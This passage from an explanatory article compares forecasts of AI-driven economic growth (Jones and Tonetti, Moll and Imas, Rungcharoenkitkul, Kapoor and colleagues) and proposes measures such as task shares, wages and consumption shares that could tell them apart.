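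### Customers and organisations

Weak consumer demand could limit growth even if machines can do the work. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, raises the concern that large-scale automation would increase the share of output going into investment. The smaller share left for consumer spending could reduce the return on AI innovation and slow it down.

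Suppose investment rises from 20% of output to 50%, and consumption falls from 80% to 50%. If output stays the same, the consumer market shrinks by more than a third. If output grows by 60%, which takes about five years at 10% annual growth, the market is as large as before. The problem is therefore most serious when automation changes the shares quickly but output grows slowly. Firms also sell to one another, so a company that makes robots for factories can do well while consumers buy less. That can't go on forever, because most investment is worthwhile only if someone eventually wants the products.

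Jones and Tonetti's simulations can't show this effect because they fix the shares of output that go to investment and research. The simulations also assume that firms switch to a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They still expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call AI transformative.

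A delay like this would make growth slower than in either simulation. If firms took 15 years to reorganise around each new machine, the fast simulation's 6% growth would arrive in about 2045 instead of 2030. Factory electrification is a good precedent for such a delay, since the main obstacle was old buildings that still worked. But the delay could be much shorter for AI, especially in office work, because AI agents can use the software and computers firms already own, and new companies can organise themselves around AI from the start. Hospitals, courts and building sites will probably take longer.

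### Which figures would tell the forecasts apart?

The forecasts differ mainly in what they assume about the tasks that people still do.

| Forecast | Growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 2.5% by 2075 | Machines take over people's remaining tasks at about 2% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | 6% by 2030, infinite just before 2060 | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
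| Jones and Tonetti, 3% of tasks stay human | Same at first, eventually 0.5% | Machines never learn the last tasks |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% as a baseline for the next 10–15 years | At least one condition for explosive growth fails |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 | Robots match people at general physical work by about 2030 |
| Rungcharoenkitkul | No figure | A shrinking consumer market could reduce the return on innovation |
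| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | No figure | People and organisations adapt more slowly than AI improves |

Growth figures will be slow to show how much AI has raised the economy's underlying growth rate. Growth of 6% in 2030 would be obvious, but a rise from 2% to 3% could come from a boom in data-centre construction or the end of a recession. It might take most of a decade to tell whether the underlying rate is 2.5% or 4%.

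The share of tasks that people do would be a more direct measure. If it shrinks by 1.7% a year, it will fall from 19% to about 17.5% in five years. If it shrinks at the computer industry's rate of 4.2% a year, it will fall to about 15.5%. ChatGPT's estimates are too rough to detect a gap of two percentage points. Researchers could track a fixed list of tasks in the same firms every year, which would also test the figures for the past.

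Wages may provide earlier evidence. If physical and personal work is the weak link, pay for electricians and nurses should rise relative to pay for office work that AI can do, at least until many office workers retrain. If general-purpose robots arrive around 2030, that relative gain should shrink within a few years. The price of an hour of robot work in an ordinary home or hospital would settle the question sooner, because Bayesian Investor's forecast holds only if that price falls below a human wage by about 2030.

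Researchers could look for the demand problem by tracking consumer spending as a share of output and the share of capacity that firms use. A falling consumption share would support Rungcharoenkitkul's argument if factories were idle, but would look like an investment boom if they were busy. To test the argument about organisations, researchers could measure how many years pass between AI matching people at a job in realistic tests and most firms in that industry using it. If the gap is still ten years for tasks that AI learned in 2026, even very capable AI will raise growth slowly.

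Capital's share of income eventually goes to 100% if machines come to do every task, and to zero if people keep 3% of the tasks. But if machines improve only at their past rate, the share stays close to today's level for decades in both cases, so it would be little help in telling them apart early on.
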